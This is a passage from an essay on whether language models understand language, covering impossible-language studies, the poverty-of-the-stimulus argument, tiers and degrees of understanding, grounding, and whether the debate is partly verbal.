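The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 20 means that the model does as badly as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Normal English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffles had the highest, followed by the shuffles that depended on sentence length. Reversed sentences were much closer to their control, which had the same marker but normal word order. The languages with a displaced verb marker had almost the same perplexity as their control, in which the marker came right after the verb.

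A finer test showed that the models learned to predict the displaced marker, but less well than a marker right after the verb. All of these models passed information about the subject's number forward in the same way, but the control model learned to do so sooner. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

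Bowers and Mitchell object that any learner would struggle with the hardest languages, because a random shuffle leaves no word order to learn and a different shuffle for every sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They think the important result is that the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the study, reply that every altered language was harder than English.

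In 2025 Tim Hunter raised a different problem: the study doesn't compare its impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. "Put the marker right after the verb" is also a rule about position, so a difference in how well models learn it and "put it four words later" might reflect a preference for short distances rather than for grammatical structure.

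Results from later studies were mixed. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to other languages and found that models did not cleanly separate all real languages from all impossible ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and altered versions of each. It usually learned both equally easily, and sometimes learned the impossible version more easily. Perplexity varied much more from one language to another than between a language and its altered versions. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a large advantage for natural language, with a final loss of 0.83 compared with 1.81 for reversed sentences, but it trained only one model per language.

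Models therefore learn some impossible languages less easily than real ones. But when the altered language is about as regular as the original, the advantage for real languages is small and inconsistent.

It is also uncertain whether people are unable to learn impossible languages. In 1993 researchers taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. He apparently learned its impossible word order and agreement rules, but not a rule that required counting words. In a 2003 study, German speakers learned real and impossible rules for Italian and Japanese equally accurately, although the two kinds of rule activated different parts of the brain. If people can learn impossible languages, a model's ability to learn them doesn't show that it differs from people. A defender of Universal Grammar can reply that these learners were adults, who might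 have treated the rules as puzzles.

### The poverty of the stimulus

From "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?", a child might conclude that one forms a question by moving the first "is" to the front. That rule would turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from cases like this. As Millière and Buckner set it out, it runs as follows:

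1. What children hear is compatible with many grammars.
2. The correct grammar isn't obviously simpler or more natural than the others.
3. Children reliably learn the correct one, without the mistakes that the others would lead to and without explicit correction.
4. So children must have innate constraints that are specific to language.

A model trained on trillions of words can't refute this argument, because it is about what children hear. But the model does count against the stronger claim that nobody could learn syntax from data without such constraints. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023), a reply to Piantadosi, stresses that children need several orders of magnitude less language than models do. Piantadosi accepts this, but cites evidence that models learn most of their syntax from the first 10 to 100 million words and mainly learn other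 things, such as facts, from the rest.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests this more directly. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence, or on only 10 million. Much of the text is transcribed speech. In the first year, the winning model did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. But it had gone through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. Many teams tried presenting simpler text first, which mostly didn't help.

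Good scores on a broad set of tests don't show whether a learner would find the correct rule for forming questions. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained models on transcripts of what adults said to young children. The models predicted this kind of speech well, but the questions they formed fitted the wrong rule better than the correct one.

The training task also matters. Earlier networks trained only to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule. When Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but a more realistic training task, their models learned the right one. This suggests that a general learner can have reason to prefer the correct grammar, which is evidence against the second premise. But the sentences were artificial, and nobody has yet shown that ordinary speech to children is enough for a model to learn the rule.

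Futrell and Mahowald add that building grammatical structure into networks lets them learn from somewhat less text, but they still need far more language than children do. This makes it less likely that innate grammar is the main thing models lack, though researchers may not have built in the right kind.

### A theory or something to explain?

A linguistic theory describes what speakers know and leaves out slips of the tongue and limits of memory, whereas a model trained to predict text has to predict typos too. Some critics conclude that language models are only models of their training text. *Modelling Language* (2024) answers that, unlike image compression, which is meant to reproduce one particular picture, training is meant to produce a model that also works on new text. To do that, the model has to capture conventions of the language. This is a good reason to call it a model of English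 as people write it, but it doesn't follow that it models what is in a speaker's head.

A theory should also rule things out. Astronomers could make Ptolemy's system fit almost any planetary path by adding enough circles, so a good fit was poor evidence for it. Chomsky makes the same complaint about language models, comparing them to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes". Piantadosi replies that a trained model carries out one specific computation, and that even before training, networks differ in what they can learn well.

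Futrell and Mahowald think linguists have been too quick to assume that a learner needs hard limits on what it can learn. Very large networks could memorize their training data, yet they often generalize better than smaller ones because they have a soft preference for simple solutions. Such a preference might explain why no community speaks a certain language, even if a determined learner could master it. But the networks' preference has to be the same as people's, and the results on impossible languages only partly support that.

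Explanation is the hardest requirement for a trained network to meet, because it can predict that speakers will reject a sentence without showing why. Futrell and Mahowald still regard linguistic theories as the best account of what speakers know, and don't claim that language models replace them. They call the models "model systems", which makes them more like fruit flies in biology. Biologists have used fruit flies to test theories of heredity, though a fruit fly isn't itself such a theory.

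Philip Resnik, a critic of Futrell and Mahowald, imagines aliens who learned to write by reading everything humans have ever written, and asks why we should expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a hard problem has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should end up resembling each other. They add that even a different solution would be informative, just as dolphin scientists could learn about catching prey by studying sharks.

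Researchers have to establish case by case whether the solutions resemble each other. Linguists had long grouped questions like "What did Ana buy?" with phrases like "the book that Ana bought", and Boguraev and colleagues found that language models treat them alike too. In that experiment, the theory came from linguistics and helped to explain the network.

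## Degrees and kinds of understanding, and whether the dispute is about a word

If models resemble people in some respects and not in others, the question "Does it understand?" may have no single answer. We don't expect one for people either. A teacher might say that a medical student understands the heart's valves well, its electrical signals roughly, and heart failure hardly at all.

### How understanding comes in degrees

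One person can understand a subject better than another in several ways. Her understanding can be broader, covering more of the subject, or deeper, going further into why things are as they are. It can also be more accurate, or more reliable, so that she gets things right however someone words the question.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. A child who thinks that humans descended from apes is wrong, strictly speaking, because humans and today's apes descended from a common ancestor. But she understands more about evolution than a child who thinks that humans have always existed.

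Christoph Kelp measures understanding by its distance from an ideal, which is to know everything about a subject and how it all fits together. Nobody reaches the ideal, so he counts someone as understanding a subject if she comes close enough to do the tasks that matter in the situation. A nurse may understand the heart well enough for her ward but not for a surgeon's exam. So when one person says that a model understands medicine and another says that it doesn't, both may be right if they have different tasks in mind.

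A profile lists these measures separately, while a score combines them. Suppose someone marks two car mechanics out of ten for breadth and depth of understanding. Rosa can repair almost any car but often can't say why a repair works, so she gets 9 for breadth and 4 for depth. Tom knows only diesel engines but knows them thoroughly, so he gets 3 and 8. With equal weights, Rosa averages 6.5 and Tom 5.5. If depth counts double, Rosa averages 5.7 and Tom 6.3. The question of who understands cars better has no answer here until someone chooses the weights.

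Profiles of ability matter more for models than for people, because people's abilities tend to go together. An adult who writes flawless English usually also knows that punching a bear is dangerous, but GPT-2 showed that we can't assume this of a model.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to see connections. They distinguish three tiers, according to what a model connects:

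- **Concepts:** The model has a single internal feature for the many descriptions and pictures of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **Facts:** It connects features in the way that things are connected in the world, for example the bridge with San Francisco. Some of these connections stay fixed after training. Others change as the model reads, like Othello-GPT's record of the board.
- **Principles:** It has a compact procedure that covers a whole class of cases, so it no longer needs to remember them one by one.

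In a simplified picture of the second tier, a single weight links the bridge feature to an "in San Francisco" feature. When the bridge feature becomes active, it activates the other through this weight, and the model has recalled a fact. In real models each feature is spread over many neurons, so the link is spread over many weights, and the same weights often encode several facts.

A procedure can be general without being a principle. Some models contain a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. Once a text has mentioned Michael Jordan, the circuit helps the model follow the next "Michael" with "Jordan". It works just as well on random strings. Beckmann and Queloz regard it as a step towards principled understanding, but it falls short because it doesn't connect any facts.

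They also separate the principles a model learned in training ("crystallized" understanding) from those it can work out when given a new kind of problem ("fluid" understanding). They thought that models were typically much weaker at fluid understanding, and cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that view harder to defend, although part of its success depended on the surrounding software.

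Their most important claim is that the higher tiers work alongside the lower ones instead of replacing them. A model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorized passages to general principles. When Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway promotes sports in general, while another promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

In 2025 Merullo and colleagues found a way to separate some of this mixture. They measured how much small changes to different parts of a model's weights raised its loss, averaged over many texts. Changes to parts used for all sorts of texts had a large effect, while changes to parts used only occasionally had a small one. Removing the occasionally used parts made the model much worse at reciting passages and answering questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was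 given nearly as well as before.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model doesn't deserve the trust we give to someone who understands a subject. Even if the model has the right principle, shortcuts can determine its answer instead, and we can't tell from a correct answer which one produced it. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice and override them, and that people look for a few principles that explain a lot.

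This is a good reason not to trust a model in an area where nobody has tested it. But mixing methods isn't a fault in itself. A shopkeeper who estimates a total and then checks the last digit catches more errors than they would using either rough method alone. A user needs to know where the model's mixture of methods fails.

### A profile of one model's calendar

Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic with months is a good example because researchers have studied both its answers and its internal activity. The table sorts their findings by tier.

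| Tier | What there is to understand | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | The months form a cycle | Its internal activity represents the months in a circle |
| Facts | August is the eighth month and February the second | It treats August as 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February |
| Principles | The months repeat every twelve | It is always right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the time over sums up to 96 |

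The model has the concepts and the facts but lacks a dependable principle, even though its circular representation of the months would make the principle easy to apply. A model can therefore represent a domain well without using that representation for everything it could.

The network that learned to add with 113 numbers has nearly the opposite profile. Its principle never fails, but it has no facts about hours, months or anything else the principle might apply to. The higher tiers therefore depend less on the lower ones than Beckmann and Queloz's word "hierarchy" suggests. They could reply that the network at least has concepts of its 113 numbers, though very thin ones.

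Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is tiny compared with the leading models of 2026. For those models, breadth and accuracy are much easier to judge than the tiers. GPT-5.5's scores on the US olympiad and on questions from new research papers suggest that its mathematics is broad and mostly accurate, but they don't show how far it relied on principles rather than on shortcuts that happened to give the same answers.

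### Three ways for words to be grounded

In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) calls a system grounded if its words or internal states have meaning for it. He thinks grounding varies along three dimensions.

Functional grounding comes from the roles things play in relation to each other. A chess bishop, for example, is whatever moves along diagonals. Lyre thinks MuZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has this kind of grounding. He thinks Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a vast search and rules of thumb supplied by programmers, does not. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding comes from contact with the things words refer to.

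Lyre argues that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and only indirect causal grounding, which comes from text written by people who have seen the world. He concludes that models understand language "at least in an elementary sense".

Lyre argues that causal grounding also has degrees. He imagines a man called Papageno who grows up in a bare room with unlimited books, newspapers, radio and telephone calls, but no pictures. He thinks current models are in essentially this position. A second Papageno also gets pictures and video, though someone could be faking them. A third perceives the world directly but can't move, and a fourth can also move around and act. Assistants that process images are already closer to the second. An agent that runs code and sees the result doesn't fit anywhere in the sequence, because it can act, but only inside a computer.

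The social dimension is the hardest to accept as a measure of understanding. In Lyre's account, a model's social grounding grows as people come to treat it as a partner in conversation. If a company released a model to a hundred million people overnight, the model's social grounding would rise even though the model itself had not changed. That might matter to whether its words mean anything, but it isn't evidence of what the model can do.

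Lyre also argues that the burden of proof is on the sceptic. We attribute meaningful states to people to explain their behaviour, so anyone who says that a model has no such states should explain how it behaves as if it had them. This argument works best for functional grounding but doesn't work for reference, because on Putnam's view two speakers could behave identically and still refer to different liquids. Lyre himself notes that this kind of meaning has no effects of its own.

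### New modes of understanding

Language models may have a different kind of understanding from people, rather than less of the same kind. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding. People, as they describe it, need little data and look for compact models with clear causes, such as Newton's theory of gravity. Language models use correlations in more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer expect statistical models to do better on problems where there is an enormous record to learn from, and people to do better where there is little data but the causes are clear.

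Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call a model's correlations "spurious", or its solutions "shortcuts", if they gave it abilities equal to human understanding. It would not make sense if the correlations held in every case that mattered. BERT's reliance on the word "not" was a shortcut because it stopped working when researchers changed the test. Researchers have to make such changes to find out whether a model's correlations hold.

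A new mode of understanding must also share enough with the old one to count as understanding. Otherwise the phrase just means good prediction. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly, without anything like a law of gravity, didn't understand gravity in a new way, at least if understanding means being able to explain. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) responds to Mitchell and Krakauer by proposing one framework for all cases, which people can adapt by choosing different questions, answers and explanations. One could then compare a student and a machine by stating which questions each has to answer and what counts as a good explanation.

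People sometimes call models' understanding "alien", which should mean more than human understanding with gaps. One way to tell the two apart is to fill a gap and see whether the errors disappear. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The right answer is that she expects chocolate, unless the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 could pass the original version but often failed to account for the transparent bag. Later researchers found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the text stated what such details implied, for instance that she could see the popcorn. That looks like a gap, because the models could apparently keep track of what someone believes but failed to infer what she could see.

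A system with alien understanding would succeed on a wide range of unfamiliar cases by a method that people don't use, and giving it facts it lacked would not make its pattern of successes and errors look like ours. Mitchell and Krakauer mention AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, and AlphaFold as systems that seem to have an alien kind of intuition. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were unusual in human games and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. All four then did better on similar positions, so people may come to share understanding that starts out alien.

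Calling a model's understanding "alien" can also become a way to excuse its failures, because the claim can't be tested if every failure is taken as a sign of a different kind of understanding. Someone who makes the claim should be able to predict what the system will do well that a person with the same weaknesses couldn't.

### What is left without the word

William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree to see a squirrel clinging to its trunk. The squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what you mean by "go round". The man is north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but he is never behind it, and once both sides have said this, they have nothing left to argue about.

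David Chalmers proposed a test for this kind of case in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state a disagreement that was part of the original one. If they can, the dispute wasn't only about the word. If they can't, it probably was, unless the word stands for something so basic that no other words can explain it.

Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like this one miss some merely verbal disputes because they concentrate on what the disputed statement means. Two people can agree on what "understand" means and still talk past each other if one is thinking of language and the other of chemistry. The test therefore works best once the parties have agreed on what is supposed to be understood.

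A parrot theorist and a world-model theorist might disagree about whether a model understands a story in which Ana borrows Ben's ladder. If they agreed not to say "understand", or near-synonyms such as "grasp", they could still disagree about whether the model has an internal state that tracks who has the ladder, whether editing that state would change its answers, and whether it would cope with a story unlike any in its training data. Researchers can test all of this, and they have found evidence for each side in other domains. Othello-GPT used an internal representation of the board to predict moves, while the taxi networks gave directions that implied a physically impossible street map of Manhattan.

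Experiments might never settle whether a model's internal state, shaped by training only on text, can be about ladders and not just about the word "ladder". Millière and Buckner warn that unstated assumptions about meaning and representation also affect what researchers accept as evidence. Defining "understand" more carefully won't remove this disagreement.

An inferentialist and a defender of conscious grasp may agree about every inference that the model makes. What they still disagree about depends on why the defender cares about consciousness:

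- He may think that no state is about anything unless it has some connection to consciousness. The inferentialist denies this, so they disagree about the mind.
- He may think that conscious grasp changes what people do, as it did for Bourget's smoker. Then he should expect a system without it to behave differently somewhere, and researchers can look.
- If he just prefers to keep the word "understand" for conscious beings, the two of them have nothing to disagree about except the word.

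The two sides shouldn't also ban the word "conscious". Without it, the defender might be unable to say what he means, but the question of whether a model has experiences still wouldn't be a verbal one. Chalmers allows for this exception.

Suppose two hospital pharmacists, Lena and Marc, have studied a model that checks prescriptions. They agree on how often it is wrong about each drug, how it works inside, what its states are about and that it has no experiences. Lena says it understands drug interactions, and Marc says it doesn't. If they can't use the word "understand", neither can say anything the other would deny. If they introduced one word for handling new prescriptions correctly by a general method and another for doing so with conscious grasp, they would agree on which applies to the model. If Marc insists that only the second is *real* understanding, he needs to explain what "real"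 adds.

But Marc may have a different objection. The hospital is writing a leaflet for nurses, and he doesn't want it to say that the model "understands" drug interactions, because he thinks nurses will stop double-checking. He and Lena then genuinely disagree about how to use the word. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, and think many disputes in philosophy are of this kind.

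| Dispute | What experiments could settle | What concerns meaning or mind | What concerns the use of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot theorist and world-model theorist | Whether the model tracks who has the ladder and uses that in new stories | Whether a state shaped only by text can be about ladders | Whether tracking a few such facts is enough to be called understanding |
| Inferentialist and defender of conscious grasp | Whether conscious grasp makes a difference to behaviour | Whether states need consciousness to be about anything | Whether to keep the word for conscious beings |
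| Lena and Marc | Nothing about the model, but perhaps how nurses react to the leaflet | Nothing | Whether to tell nurses that the model "understands" |

Very few actual disputes are like Lena and Marc's, because hardly anyone knows as much about a model as they do. Most people who argue about whether language models understand also disagree about what the models can do or how they do it, so only part of the debate is verbal.

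### Why the choice of word can matter

Marc has a point about the nurses. If Lena tells a nurse that a colleague understands blood thinners, the nurse will reasonably expect him to deal with a patient on a combination of drugs he has never been asked about. Saying the same of a model invites the same trust, which is dangerous if the model does well only on common combinations. Mitchell and Krakauer give this as a reason for taking the debate seriously, since people may rely on machines to diagnose diseases, drive cars and look after the elderly.

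The word also affects how people treat what a model tells them. We give more weight to an accountant who understands a company's books than to someone reading out her notes, partly because the accountant could explain the figures if we asked. Similarly, a student who copies a correct proof doesn't deserve the marks, and whether a model understood a proof it produced could affect how we divide the credit between it and the mathematician who used it.

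People also blame someone more for ignoring a warning if she understood it. With a chatbot, it matters more who else is responsible. A company that advertises a chatbot as understanding its refund policy encourages customers to rely on the answers. The company can't reasonably excuse a mistake by saying that everyone knows chatbots only predict text.

Trust requires reliability on new cases, while blame may require an agent who could have acted on what it understood. A leaflet that read "tested on adults, misses 3 drug interactions in 100, not tested on children" (the figures are invented) would help nurses more than one stating whether the model understood drugs.

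### The pragmatic view

According to van Dijk and colleagues, we attribute understanding to each other because it is useful. If a woman is running towards a bus stop, we can predict that she may wave to the driver by assuming she wants to catch the bus, without knowing anything about her neurons. This is Dennett's approach, which the paper extends to language models. A colleague who is told that a model "has confused the two drugs" can work out how to reword a request, which a list of the model's weights wouldn't help them do. But physics is more useful for landing a rover on Mars than guesses about what the rover wants.

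Van Dijk and colleagues also complain that critics who deny models "real" understanding seldom explain what it is. If a fluent Chinese speaker replaced the man in Searle's room, the people outside wouldn't notice any difference. They accept that scientists may have good reason not to attribute understanding to models, because scientists also want their descriptions to be simple, to apply widely and to fit with other theories.

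The view explains very well why programmers who don't think a model has a mind still say it "knows" or "wants" something. But it goes too far in implying that outward behaviour is the only evidence, since researchers can also look inside a model.

Whether a description is useful also depends on its purpose. A company may find it useful for customers to believe that its chatbot understands them, even if the belief misleads them. If the purpose is to predict what a model will do, judging whether a description is useful requires evidence of how the model behaves. Anyone who assumed that GPT-3.5 understood other people's beliefs as an adult does would have mispredicted its answers about the transparent bag. A profile that included this weakness would have allowed better predictions than a plain "yes" or "no".

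### Do degrees avoid the question?

Searle anticipated the appeal to degrees of understanding. In his 1980 paper on the Chinese room, he wrote that he understood English stories well, French ones less well, German ones still less and Chinese ones not at all. His car and his adding machine understood nothing, because they were "not in that line of business". Someone who agrees with him will object to profiling a language model's understanding, because one can't measure how much a thing understands before establishing that it is the kind of thing that understands at all. Whether language models are that kind of thing is one of the central questions Mitchell and Krakauer list in the debate, and they don't claim to have answered it.

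The objection is right that being able to construct a scale doesn't justify using it. Lyre's verdict of "elementary" understanding is easy to reach if any internal structure that matches the world counts as some understanding. On a generous enough scale, the tram computer with its fifteen memory cells would score above zero. People who talk about degrees of understanding therefore have to say what their scale measures and what the minimum requirement is for a place on it.

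Most accounts of understanding allow models to have it in degrees. If understanding is a set of abilities, or a network of connections that a system uses, a system could have a little of it, and many models have more than a little. The objection that models have none at all is strongest if understanding requires consciousness. No amount of skill with contracts would then give a model even a little understanding, and its profile of abilities would describe something else. But the profile would still help a lawyer decide whether to let the model draft a lease.
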